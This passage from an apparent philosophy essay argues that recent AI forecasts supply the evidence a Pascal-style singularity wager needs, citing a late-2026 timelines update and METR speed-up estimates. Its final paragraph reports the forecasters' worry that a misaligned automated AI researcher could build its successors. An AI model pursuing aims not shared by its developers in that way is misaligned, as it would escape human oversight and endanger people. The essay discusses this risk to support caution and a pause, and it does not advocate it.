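Pascal's wager only partly supports the Bringsjords' charge of fideism. Pascal gives up on settling by reason whether God exists, which is a large part of what fideists do, but unlike them he offers a reason to believe, namely what the believer stands to gain. Someone who prepares for a singularity because of the stakes has the same sort of reason and needs no faith. But the Bringsjords could answer that a finite wager requires a probability, and that no one can justify assigning one without evidence. That objection is stronger than the charge of fideism, and the best way to answer it is to provide evidence.

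### The forecast of November 2026

There is much more evidence now than in 2011. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how soon advanced AI will arrive. They give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be roughly what Chalmers calls AI+, one step short of superintelligence. They also think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow the work down.

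Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they extended several recent trends, without assuming any further speed-up from automation, they mostly got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028 for the AI researcher.

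There are reasons to be careful with these figures. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given AI a less than 4 per cent chance of speeding up progress this much by November 2026. They had been badly wrong about the pace of change, and a forecast that has moved so far in three months could move back. They also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

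Even so, these probabilities are far higher than those that make a bet Pascalian. If the forecasters' lowest figure, 35 per cent, were ten times too high, the probability would still be 3.5 per cent, at which preparation in the illustration is worth 34 units. The figure would have to be more than 350 times too high for the probability to be below 1 in 1,000. The forecasts also cover only the period to the end of 2027, whereas Chalmers allowed centuries.

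People who accept these odds can still make opposite bets. Lifland and colleagues think that AI companies are not on track to make an automated researcher share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They therefore call for a pause or a substantial slowing of development, ideally across the whole industry and followed by an international agreement. Someone who accepted their dates but expected the machines to be safe could want to go faster.
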